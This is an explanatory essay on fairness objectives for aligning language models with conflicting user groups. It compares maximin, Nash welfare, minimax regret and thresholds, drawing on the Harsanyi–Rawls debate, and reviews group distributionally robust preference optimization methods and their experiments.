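|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Maximin and leximin | Always B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Nash welfare, equal weights | Always B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Nash welfare, population weights | A and B equally often | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Minimax regret | Always B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Threshold of 0.45 | A 25%, B 75% | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

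Maximin and leximin agree here, but maximin can be wasteful. It ranks a policy that gives the groups (0.6, 0.6) equal to one that gives them (0.9, 0.6), although the second makes one group better off and neither worse off. Rawls states a leximin version of the difference principle for such cases, but he expects them to be rare in a real economy, where large gains to the best-off can nearly always be used to help the worst-off. They are likely to be more common for a language model, because maximin cannot choose between two responses when the worst-off group is indifferent between them.

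#### Nash welfare

Population-weighted Nash welfare falls between the mean and maximin. If the model gives B with probability b and A otherwise, the majority's utility is 1 − 0.4b and the minority's is 0.6b. The objective (1 − 0.4b)^0.8 · (0.6b)^0.2 is highest at b = 0.5. A policy that gives any group zero utility scores zero, so the minority always gets some utility if possible. But further gains for the minority count for less as its utility rises.

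Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, defend the equal-weight version for systems that serve several people, or agents, through a series of actions. They set out four requirements for a measure of fairness:

- If a policy is better for one agent and worse for none, it scores higher.
- The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each agent's utilities under them.
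- It makes no difference which agent is which.
- If one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score.

They prove that, when at least four actions are available in each situation, only Nash welfare and increasing functions of it meet all four requirements. Maximin fails the first two. The broader family it belongs to, generalized Gini welfare, also fails to meet all four. This family ranks the agents from worst-off to best-off and gives the worse-off larger weights. The proof is persuasive only to those who accept the second requirement, which treats a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 as just as important as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Someone who thinks the first rise matters more can reject that requirement.

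The weights depend on who counts as an agent. If the agents are the two groups, the weights are equal and the model always gives B. If the agents are 100 individual users, the product contains the majority's utility 80 times and the minority's 20 times, which produces the population-weighted result.

Nash welfare also provides a minimum guarantee. Mandal and Gan prove that, with n agents, each gets at least 1/n of what it would get under maximin. The same kind of argument gives a guarantee for the weighted version when no utility is negative. If the policy with the highest weighted Nash welfare gives the groups utilities u_g, then any other policy, with utilities v_g, satisfies

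Σ w(g) · v_g / u_g ≤ 1

since otherwise moving slightly towards the other policy would raise the objective. No term in the sum can therefore exceed 1, so u_g is at least w(g) · v_g for every group. Each group gets at least its population share of the best it could have had. The minority in the example can count on 0.2 and actually gets 0.3. For a group of 1% of users, however, the guarantee is only a hundredth of its best result.

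#### Minimax regret

Wald's maximin and Savage's minimax regret are two of the four criteria that *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists for decisions in which the probabilities are unknown. They agree in the example because both groups could get a utility of 1 from their favourite response. If the minority's utility for C is only 0.7, maximin still gives B every time, but minimax regret gives A 30% of the time and B otherwise. The majority then gets a utility of 0.72 and the minority 0.42, for a mean of 0.66. Both groups are 0.28 short of their best result, and the minority gets less because its best result is lower.

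This change is awkward because the model gives response C neither before nor after it. Minimax regret can depend on a response that nobody receives, which also gives groups a reason to exaggerate how much they like that response.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, use a milder version of minimax regret that minimizes the average of each group's regret raised to a power. With a power of one, this is equivalent to maximizing the mean, and higher powers give more weight to large regrets. They apply it to a mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents in Germany. The programme improved job prospects for adolescents from poorer families but worsened them for those from better-off families. They ask what a planner should do if family background can't be taken into account, perhaps for legal reasons.

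Mentoring everyone gives the highest mean, with regrets of 0 for the poorer group and 0.22 for the better-off group. With squared regret, the best rule mentors 88% of the adolescents, and the regrets are 0.08 and 0.19. With cubed regret, it mentors 82%, and the regrets are 0.12 and 0.18. On these figures, the minimax-regret rule would mentor about 75%, leaving both groups with a regret of about 0.17. A model without information about which group a user belongs to faces the same problem as this planner, and mixing responses spreads the regret between groups in the same way.

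#### From the mean to the minimum

A developer who finds the mean too harsh and maximin too strict can also choose a point between them. Park and colleagues combine the utilities r₁, …, r_N of N people for a response into a single score:

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) · log((1/N) · Σ exp(α · r_i))

The score is defined as the mean at α = 0 and approaches the lowest utility as α falls towards −∞. A positive α favours the best-off. In the example, B scores 0.60 for every α because everyone likes it equally. A scores 0.80 at α = 0, 0.70 at α = −1 and 0.59 at α = −2, so the best response changes from A to B at about α = −1.9.

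Park and colleagues apply the formula to each response separately and then average the results over the policy, which matters when there is no compromise like B. If the model can only give A or C, A scores higher at every finite α, and the minority gets nothing. Maximin applied to each group's average utility would give A and C equally often, so each group's average utility would be 0.5. Scoring responses separately penalizes answers that are terrible for somebody, but it does not lead the model to alternate between answers that favor different groups.

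### Comparing utilities across people

All these results assume that a utility of 0.6 means the same for both groups. Comparison data do not establish this, so we also change the minority's utilities in two ways that preserve its ranking of the responses and of lotteries over them. In the first column of results, we add 1 to all the minority's utilities, and in the second, we double the original utilities.

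| Objective | Minority's utilities plus 1 | Minority's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Always A | Always A |
| Maximin | Always A | A 37.5%, B 62.5% |
| Nash welfare, population weights | Always A | A and B equally often, as before |
| Minimax regret | Always B, as before | B 71%, C 29% |

Maximin depends on both the starting point and the units of each group's scale, while Nash welfare depends only on the starting point. The mean and minimax regret depend on the units. Doubling the minority's scores reduces its protection under maximin, because the group looks better off, but increases its protection under minimax regret, because its losses look larger. Doubling does not change the result under the mean here, though tripling would move it to B.

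A natural fix for Nash welfare is to measure each person's utility from that person's worst response. Park and colleagues mention this version, known as Nash bargaining. It removes the dependence on the starting point, but the result now depends on how bad the worst response is. Suppose the possible responses also include an insult that the model would never give, with utility 0 for the majority and −1 for the minority. Measured from their worst response, the minority's utilities for A, B and C become 1, 1.6 and 2. Population-weighted Nash bargaining then gives A every time, so adding the insult removes all of the minority's influence.

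The economist John Harsanyi thought that people can compare utilities well enough. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he argues that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so comparing your utility with mine means asking how satisfied I would be with your circumstances, biology and life history. Such judgments are often wrong, but he points out that we make them whenever we decide which friend needs our time more.

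Rawls replies that making these comparisons every day doesn't mean we understand their basis or should accept them. The difference principle needs much less information. Once we know which position is worst, only the preferences of the people in it matter, and we never have to add their gains to other people's losses. This advantage partly disappears for a language model. In the example, the minority is worst off under A and the majority under C, so maximin has to find the mixture at which the two groups are equally well off, which requires measuring both on a common scale.

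Percentiles provide such a scale, but they don't settle the argument between Harsanyi and Rawls, because they leave out how much people care.

### Large losses for small gains

Even with perfect measurements, maximin can require most users to give up a great deal so that the worst-off gain very little. Harsanyi describes a doctor who has two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle would require treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the drug would do the other patient far more good.

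The same problem arises when the model can choose only between B, with utilities (0.6, 0.6), and a new response D, with utilities (1, 0.59). Maximin always chooses B, which gives four-fifths of users 0.4 less than D would and the rest 0.01 more.

Harsanyi starts from the same veil of ignorance but argues that people who don't know who they will be should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize their expected utility, which means maximizing the mean. In the original example they would choose A, with an expected utility of 0.80. Harsanyi argues that choosing by maximin amounts to treating it as almost certain that you will be the worst-off person, whereas the chance of being in the minority here is 20%.

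Rawls accepts that maximin is a poor general rule for choices under uncertainty, but considers it reasonable under three conditions: the person choosing has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum, and faces alternatives that could lead to results that are hard to accept. The first condition often fails for a developer, who may know roughly how large each group of users is. Whether the other two hold depends on the prompt. A utility of zero might mean a summary of the wrong length for one prompt and dangerous medical advice for another, and maximin is much easier to defend for the medical prompt.

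In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also separates maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defends the standard without relying on the rule. According to Harsanyi's postscript, Rawls answers the medical example in this paper by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi replies that scale makes no difference, because a whole health system also has to decide whether to favour the patients it can help most or the most hopelessly ill.

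A stronger reply in *A Theory of Justice* is that extreme trades do not arise in real societies. Rawls considers the objection that a billion dollars for the better-off could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He answers that institutions don't allow anyone to shift expectations freely from one person to another, and that equal liberties and open opportunities tend to keep inequalities down. A language model has no such institutions around it, and a developer can shift probability between responses by any amount. Whether trades like the one between B and D are common is therefore an empirical question about the groups' preferences.

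The other objectives handle this case better. Both versions of Nash welfare give D every time, as does any threshold up to 0.59. Minimax regret gives D about 98% of the time. The score from Park and colleagues favours B only when α is below about −160. A developer can therefore give the worst-off much more weight without making such an extreme sacrifice.

Thresholds are also a serious rival to maximin within Rawls's own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* describes a "principle of restricted utility", which protects basic liberties and opportunities, guarantees a decent social minimum and then maximizes average utility. Rawls conceded that the maximin rule for uncertain choices cannot show that the difference principle is better than restricted utility, because the minimum already rules out intolerable results.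 He argued instead that people at the minimum would feel left behind if others' further gains brought them nothing, and that people would constantly dispute how high the minimum should be. The second problem also applies to a developer choosing t. In the example, any threshold from 0 to 0.6 is feasible, and the utilities don't determine which one is right.

Harsanyi conceded that maximin can be a useful approximation in fields such as taxation because it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people. A developer with rough reward models might favour it for the same reason, at least where it gives results similar to maximising the mean.

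### Groups that nothing satisfies

Some groups may give low scores to everything. Suppose the minority's utilities for A, B and C are 0, 0.05 and 0.1, while the majority's are still 1, 0.6 and 0. Maximin now selects C about 85% of the time and B otherwise, leaving both groups with a utility of about 0.09. The majority gets less than 10% of its maximum utility, and the minority still dislikes nearly everything.

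Minimax regret avoids this because the minority can never lose more than 0.1. It gives A about 78% of the time and B otherwise, which yields utilities of about (0.91, 0.01). A threshold also limits a group's claim, because the group loses its priority once it reaches the threshold. But no policy can meet a utility threshold of 0.3 for this minority. A percentile threshold works better, since even a group that dislikes every response still prefers some to others.

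However, low scores can have different causes. The minority may be fussy, or it may speak a language in which the model writes badly. In the second case its regret is small only because no available policy serves it well, so a minimax regret rule would treat a serious failure as a minor one. Philosophers including Amartya Sen have made a related objection to Rawls's theory, that the same income does not give a person with a serious disability the same opportunities as others. Rawls agreed that using the same measure for people with and without such disabilities would be unfair, and he left care for disabilities to other principles. A developer could likewise treat poor performance in a language as a fault to correct, instead of compensating its speakers with more influence over the answers.

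### Groups with harmful demands

A welfare objective counts every preference, including a preference for hurting someone. Suppose the minority in the original example wants help harassing a colleague. Response A refuses, B helps partially, and C helps fully. Maximin would choose B, so the model would give some help with the harassment. The calculation does not include the colleague's interests unless the colleague is also a user.

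Rawls avoids this by putting constraints before the objective. The difference principle maximizes the prospects of the least advantaged only among arrangements that respect equal liberties, and people may pursue whatever plans they like as long as these don't violate the principles of justice. For a language model, the developer would first remove the responses that cross a fixed limit and then apply maximin, or another objective, to the rest. In this example only A remains, so the minority gets zero utility, and the others owe it no compensation.

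This order differs from subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward, because a group that wants a response badly enough can outweigh any finite penalty but not a hard constraint. The developer should also calculate regret only over the permitted responses, since otherwise the minority would have a large regret that pulls other answers in its favour. Nash welfare needs a similar correction, because if every permitted response gives a group zero utility, every policy scores zero. The developer then has to leave that group out of the product of utilities.

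Constraints solve the problem only if they are well chosen. Someone still has to decide which demands are harmful, and an overly broad constraint could remove every response that an unpopular but harmless minority likes. None of the objectives would reveal the mistake, because they apply only to the responses that remain.

### Choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they did not know their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023) with 2,508 online participants, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in a group with three bots that appeared to be human. The four members had fields with different numbers of trees, and an AI assistant could help some members.

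Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could help the members who were worst off at the start, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose. The others chose behind the veil, before learning theirs. In the table, an odds ratio of 2 means the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were twice as high behind the veil.

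| Study | Participants | Design | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described harvest | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same, with a larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

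The two large studies suggest that the effect is real but much smaller than in the first study. The result of study 4 is odd, since participants still favoured the worst-off when no other human could benefit. In study 5, participants saw the same kind of bar charts without a description of the principles in words, and the effect was no longer significant. The wording in the other studies, which described one group as "most disadvantaged", may therefore have contributed to participants' choices.

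After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned everyone a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In study 2, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the control group, who had known their field. Among participants who had chosen the largest harvest and would now gain by switching, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%. Support for the worst-off was thus more stable when people had chosen it behind the veil. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference of this kind between the veil and control groups.

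Weidinger and colleagues also looked at why people chose the principles they did. In study 1, mentions of fairness explained 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5% and political views at most 2.5%. This counts against the idea that people choose maximin simply out of caution. But participants gave their reasons only after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to call that choice fair, whatever their original motive.

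The experiments support something like Rawls's own principle better than they support maximin over preferences. Trees that earn money resemble income more than satisfaction with an answer. Everyone wanted more of them, and no group objected to what another group liked. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, and all of them lived in the UK in the studies whose recruitment rules the researchers describe. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Frohlich and others in which people supported a guaranteed floor combined with maximizing the total, and suggest testing such principles for AI.

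## Group distributionally robust optimization on preference data

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) works directly on the recorded comparisons, whereas maximin and its alternatives all need an estimate of how much each group values each response. Group DRO trains one model to minimize its prediction error on the group whose choices it predicts worst. This is a kind of maximin with prediction error in place of dissatisfaction, so its value as a minimum guarantee depends on how closely prediction error is related to dissatisfaction.

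### A game between a learner and an adversary

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the data, which makes sense if future users will resemble the people who supplied it. DRO prepares for the case where they don't. The developer chooses a set U of data distributions that might occur and imagines a game between two players. A learner picks the model's parameters θ, and an adversary then picks the distribution Q in U on which the model does worst. The learner's problem is

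min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(θ)]

If U contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. A larger U gives more protection, but training must also account for distributions that may never occur.

In group DRO, U consists of all mixtures of a few known groups. The adversary gives each group g a weight α(g), and the weights add up to one. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g's data, the mixture's average loss is Σ α(g) · L_g(θ), which is highest when the adversary puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The learner therefore minimizes the worst group's loss, however few users belong to that group.

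Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO fails in large neural networks when applied naively. Such a network can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero for all groups and the adversary has no high-loss group to give more weight. The network can still do badly on new examples from some groups. Stronger regularization, by penalizing large parameters more or stopping training earlier, solved much of the problem. It raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. The same problem could easily arise in preference training, where the model has billions of parameters and a small group may supply only a few hundred comparisons.

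### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and colleagues apply group DRO to direct preference optimization (DPO). Their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, minimizes

L(π) = max over g of L_DPO(π, D_g)

where D_g is the set of comparisons from group g, with the group's label in each prompt. They abbreviate the method as GRPO, but those letters usually stand for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. The version with the DPO loss also has the less ambiguous name GR-DPO.

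The training algorithm runs the game one comparison at a time. N is the total number of comparisons, and N_g is the number from group g.

1. Pick a group at random, with probability N_g / N, and then one of its comparisons.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that comparison and multiply the group's weight by exp(η · ℓ · N / N_g), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
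4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce ℓ, with a step proportional to α(g) · N / N_g.

The factor N / N_g corrects for group size. A group with 20% of the data comes up in one draw out of five, so each of its comparisons counts five times. Without this factor, the algorithm would respond more slowly to the losses of smaller groups.

The exponential update is easiest to see with two groups of equal size, using each group's full loss instead of its loss on a single comparison. Suppose the losses are 0.4 and 0.9, both weights start at 0.5, and the step size is 1. The weights become 0.5 · e^0.4 ≈ 0.75 and 0.5 · e^0.9 ≈ 1.23, which rescale to about 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be about 0.27 and 0.73 after the second update and 0.08 and 0.92 after the fifth, because they depend on each group's accumulated loss. Normally the extra weight improves the model's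 predictions for the second group, and the weights settle once the two losses are equal.

In step 4, the parameters move in the direction

α(g) · σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)) · [∇ log π(y₁) − ∇ log π(y₂)]

apart from constant factors. Here y₁ is the response the annotator chose, and r is the reward that the policy implies. The term in brackets makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The middle term is ordinary DPO's own emphasis on mistakes. It is 0.88 if the model ranks the rejected response two units higher, and 0.12 if it ranks the chosen one two units higher. Group DRO adds only the first term, which raises or lowers the influence of a whole group.

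#### A squared loss

DPO has a weakness when the data contain each comparison only once. The recorded winner then looks like a certain winner, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implied rewards grows, so training can override the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also make a group-robust version, GR-IPO, of an earlier method called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). IPO gives the gap a fixed target:

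L_IPO(π) = E[(h − 1/(2β))²], where h = log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))

For a policy that is linear in fixed features, weighted least-squares regression gives an exact formula for the best parameters under any given group weights. The algorithm can then alternate between updating the group weights and solving the regression.

#### Convergence

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the algorithm's worst-group loss approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of order T^(−1/2), where T is the number of steps. With K groups, the expected gap is at most

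2 · √(10 · (N / N_min) · (B_θ² · B_∇² + K · B_ℓ² · log K) / T)

N_min is the size of the smallest group's dataset, and the three constants B are upper limits on the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The number of steps also grows with N / N_min, which is 2 for two equal groups, 5 for an 80/20 split, and 100 if the smallest group supplies 1% of the data.

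The theorem requires a convex loss, a bounded convex set of parameters, and gradients and losses that stay within fixed limits. These conditions hold if the developer trains only the last layer of the language model, but not if training also changes earlier layers. The theorem applies to the average of the parameters over all training steps, not to the final parameters. It covers only the loss on the training data, so it does not rule out the overfitting that Sagawa and colleagues observed.

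### Experiments with groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on two synthetic groups whose true utilities they knew. Each group chose among eight responses, and the training data contained 300 comparisons. In some tests one group supplied 80% of the data, and in others one group's preferences were harder to learn because its comparisons paired each response with the most similar alternative instead of the most different one. The baselines were ordinary DPO and IPO, and versions of both that give more weight to comparisons from smaller groups.

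The group-robust methods did little better than simple reweighting when the groups differed only in size. When the groups differed only in difficulty, the robust methods reduced the worst group's loss, while simple reweighting had no effect. The robust methods' advantage was clearest when the groups differed in both. The researchers acknowledge that the method offers little when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

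The synthetic tests also show that loss can be a poor measure of a group's satisfaction. The researchers measured each group's reward error, the utility it loses if the model follows its own top choice instead of the group's true favourite. In one variant, both groups' utilities used the same features of the responses but weighted them differently. There, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, so it predicted the protected group's preferences better while giving that group worse answers. GR-DPO did not have this problem and had the lowest reward error in that variant.

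The test on real data used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on answers from five countries:

| Country | Questions | Questions held out for testing (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 57 |
| Egypt | 570 | 57 |
| India | 376 | 38 |
| China | 309 | 31 |
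| Japan | 712 | 71 |

Each prompt named a country and asked for its people's opinion, and the model answered with a letter. Each comparison used the country's most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser.

GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO and a higher worst-group accuracy (the share of test comparisons in which the model ranked the winner first). The five countries' losses also became more equal. The researchers report these results in charts, without exact figures. They used a β of 0.01, which makes the target gap 50, so an unchanged reference model has a loss of 2,500. The chart of worst-group losses after training has marks from 1,600 to 2,000, and the chart of worst-group accuracy has marks at 70% and 75%, so the gain in accuracy is probably several percentage points. The test sets are so small that a single question changes a country's accuracy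 by one to three points, although the researchers averaged over five training runs.

GR-IPO gave more weight to the second and fifth groups, which the model had predicted worst before preference training. If the numbering follows the order of the countries in the table, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so a developer who corrected only for group size would have given it less weight.

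The experiment always treated the most popular answer in a country as the preferred one, so it left out disagreement within the country. If 51% of Egyptians prefer one answer and 49% another, the training data include only the first. Higher accuracy for Egypt therefore means the model is better at identifying the majority view there.

#### Later tests

Later work has mostly applied the idea to groups of tasks instead of groups of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts problems by difficulty and treats each level as a group. *FairPO* (2025) builds on Ramesh and colleagues' objective to train classifiers that assign several labels at once.

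The most direct test of the group method is less encouraging. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three kinds of protection in one training objective. An adversary reweights groups, shifts the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss most, and flips a small share of the preference labels. With only the first of these switched on, their method includes that of Ramesh and colleagues as a special case. They trained small models on preferences about emotional text and measured accuracy on the worst of six groups, both on ordinary test data and after changing the data in various ways. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results were:

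| Test data | DPO | Group weights only | Shifted prompts only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 77.8% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Different group proportions | 76.2% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Synonyms in the prompts | 77.0% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| Different preferences | 78.2% | 79.2% | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| All changes together | 76.4% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 79.9% |

Group weights alone never changed the worst group's accuracy by more than 1.3 points, and the differences were even smaller with a second model, Llama-3.2-1B. With Qwen, shifting the prompts helped the worst group much more than group weights did, although that technique doesn't use the groups. The worst group may have suffered from poor generalization, which regularization can improve but reweighting can't. However, an algorithm formed the six groups by sorting prompts and responses by similarity,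 so they weren't groups of people with conflicting preferences. The result casts doubt on group weights as a general remedy but doesn't settle how well they work for real user groups.

### When the model knows the group

The prompts in the survey experiment named the country, so in theory the ordinary optimum was also optimal for the worst-off country, provided the model could represent any policy. Ramesh and colleagues prove this by comparing every policy with the best one for each group. For a prompt x from group g, write π*_g for the best policy under the usual objective of reward minus the drift penalty. The value of any other policy π is then

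β · log Z(x, g) − β · KL(π ‖ π*_g)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π*_g, and since each group has its own prompts, the model can achieve this for every group at once. The resulting policy is best for each group separately, so it is best under any group weights.

The situation is different if the model cannot see the group. In the earlier example, 80% of users pick y₁ nine times in ten and the other 20% pick y₂ nine times in ten. With unlimited data, DPO training gives these results:

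| Training | Predicted chance that y₁ wins | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, group unknown | 74% for everyone | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| Worst-group, group unknown | 50% for everyone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary, group known | 90% for the majority, 10% for the minority | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Without the label, group DRO changes the answer substantially. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the trained model does too, and the majority loses some of its advantage. With the label, ordinary training already serves both groups as well as possible, so in theory group DRO cannot improve on it. Group DRO can still help in practice when data, model capacity or training time are limited. The improvement for the five countries must come from such limits, so the survey experiment is little evidence of how group DRO would choose a common answer when groups disagree.

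A developer who finds the worst-group objective too strict can soften it. Ramesh and colleagues propose a parameter χ between 0 and 1:

L(π) = (1 − χ) · Σ μ(g) · L_g(π) + χ · max over g of L_g(π)

The fixed weights μ(g) add up to one and may be equal. The adversary controls only a share χ of the total weight, so group g always keeps a weight of at least (1 − χ) · μ(g). With two equally weighted groups and χ = 0.5, neither group's weight can fall below 0.25. In a synthetic test, raising χ from 0 to 1 lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average loss. How to choose χ for a real application is an open question.

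### Groups with noisy answers

A high loss can mean that the model neglects a group, but it can also mean that the group's choices are hard to predict. If people in a group pick y₁ with probability p, no model can achieve an expected DPO loss below

−p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

This is 0.33 for a group that chooses the same way nine times in ten, and 0.69 for a group that splits evenly. More data won't necessarily lower it. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that much of the noise in preference data is permanent, because judgments are subjective and the same annotator may answer differently on another day.

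Suppose two groups of equal size get the same answer. The first group picks y₁ nine times in ten, and the second picks at random. In the table, a group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss any model could achieve for it.

| Objective | Predicted chance that y₁ wins | Excess loss, first group | Excess loss, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 70% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 50% | 0.37 | 0 |
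| Lowest worst-group excess loss | 72% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Group DRO fits the model exactly to the second group's 50/50 split, so the model does not reflect the first group's clear preference. The second group may gain nothing from this, because its members may not care which response they get.

A group label does not fully solve the problem. Before preference training, the policy equals the reference model, so it predicts 50% for every comparison and has a loss of 0.69 for both groups. Since the second group's loss can't fall further, the untrained model already minimizes the worst-group loss. Training usually still teaches the model something about the first group because both groups start with some weight, but the first group's weight shrinks as soon as its loss drops. If the losses stood at 0.33 and 0.69 with a step size of 1, the first group's weight would fall from 50% to about 2.5% after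 ten full updates.

#### Subtracting the best achievable loss

The remedy is to minimize the largest excess loss instead of the largest loss. A source's excess loss is its loss beyond that of the best candidate for that source. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, illustrate the difference by using one number, either 0.3 or 0.6, to estimate the averages of two data sources under squared error. The first source always produces 0.1, while the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. DRO selects 0.6 because its largest loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But the second source's randomness adds an unavoidable 0.25 to its loss under either estimate. The largest excess loss is 0.21 for 0.6 and only 0.03 for 0.3, so 0.3 is the better estimate for the two sources together.

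Groups can have different achievable losses even when their annotators are neither careless nor indifferent. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that this can happen to two groups from the same population just because one dataset records more about each case. An excess loss of zero, by contrast, means for every group that the chosen kind of model can't do any better.

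Subtracting each group's best achievable loss can also lead to a poor choice of model, as in this example, which is similar to one Agarwal and Zhang describe. The best achievable losses are 0 for one group and 0.4 for another. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and a second has losses of 0.51 and 0.4. The largest excess loss is 0.5 for the first model and 0.51 for the second, so the rule selects the first. Plain DRO would select the second, which is almost as good for one group and far better for the other.

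The developer also has to estimate each group's best achievable loss, which in effect means training a separate model for each group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and Tu, 2023) does this alongside the main training and proves a bound on the estimation errors when the loss is convex. A large language model trained on a small group's few comparisons may learn little from them, so that the estimate is too high, the group seems better served than it is, and the main training gives it too little weight. The separate model may instead memorize the comparisons, which makes the estimate too low and gives the group too much weight.

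A deeply divided group can also produce random-looking answers. If half the members always want y₁ and the other half always want y₂, the group's best achievable loss is again 0.69, and subtracting it treats the conflict as noise. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, found that DPO does not reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. Their alternative first estimates how common each belief is in the group, then trains the model on the preferences that go with each belief. A developer who can identify these subgroups can protect them directly. Otherwise, the adversary can concentrate on the worst-served fraction of users, whatever their group, which leads to an objective called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

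### Uncertain preferences are a different problem

Much of the recent work on "robust" preference training has a different goal. The adversary in these methods represents the developer's uncertainty about which prompts users will send or what the annotators' choices mean, and does not choose between groups of people.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects against shifts in the prompts. Its adversary can replace the training distribution with any other within a fixed distance. This may help a minority that asks unusual questions. But if both groups send the same prompts, changing how often each prompt occurs doesn't alter the pooled preference on any of them. In the example with the 80% majority, y₁ still wins 74% of the time.

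Other methods assume that some of the recorded choices are wrong. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* lets the adversary change the probability that one response beats another, within limits. Jian and Yang let the adversary flip a share ρ of the labels. When ρ is below one half, training then moves the gap between the implied rewards toward log((1 − ρ) / ρ) instead of making it ever larger. At ρ = 0.05 this gap is 2.9, which corresponds to a 95% chance that the recorded winner is really better. This makes the policy less extreme, and a minority may get its preferred response somewhat more often as a side effect, although the majority's favourite still ranks first.

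*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) comes closer to addressing the problem of changing groups. Its methods protect against shifts in the whole distribution of preference data, and it tests the resulting models on mixtures of preferences absent from training. The methods did better than earlier robust and ordinary ones. However, a model can do well on average across a new mixture and still do badly on the smaller part of it.

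Errors in the learned reward are the concern of Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A policy that maximizes an imperfect reward model too aggressively eventually gets worse by people's real standards, even as its score keeps rising. Standard DRO prepares for the reward function that gives the policy the lowest value. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret, comparing the policy with the best one under the same possible reward function. They scored each method during training with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for people's true preferences:

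| Method | Highest gold reward |
|---|---|
| Regret version of DRO | 1.43 |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 1.27 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm | 1.20 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 |

Standard DRO guarded so heavily against the worst case that it did worse than training without that protection. As with noisy groups, comparing results with the best achievable result worked better than looking only at the worst result.

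But this regret is measured for the population as a whole. Wang and colleagues assume that users have different rewards and show that the objective depends only on the average reward. In the example used to compare maximin with other methods, the average utility was 0.8 for response A, the majority's favourite, and 0.6 for the compromise B. If the errors in these averages add up to less than 0.2, A has a higher average than B under every reward function the adversary can choose. Both the regret version and standard DRO then always choose A, and the minority gets zero utility.

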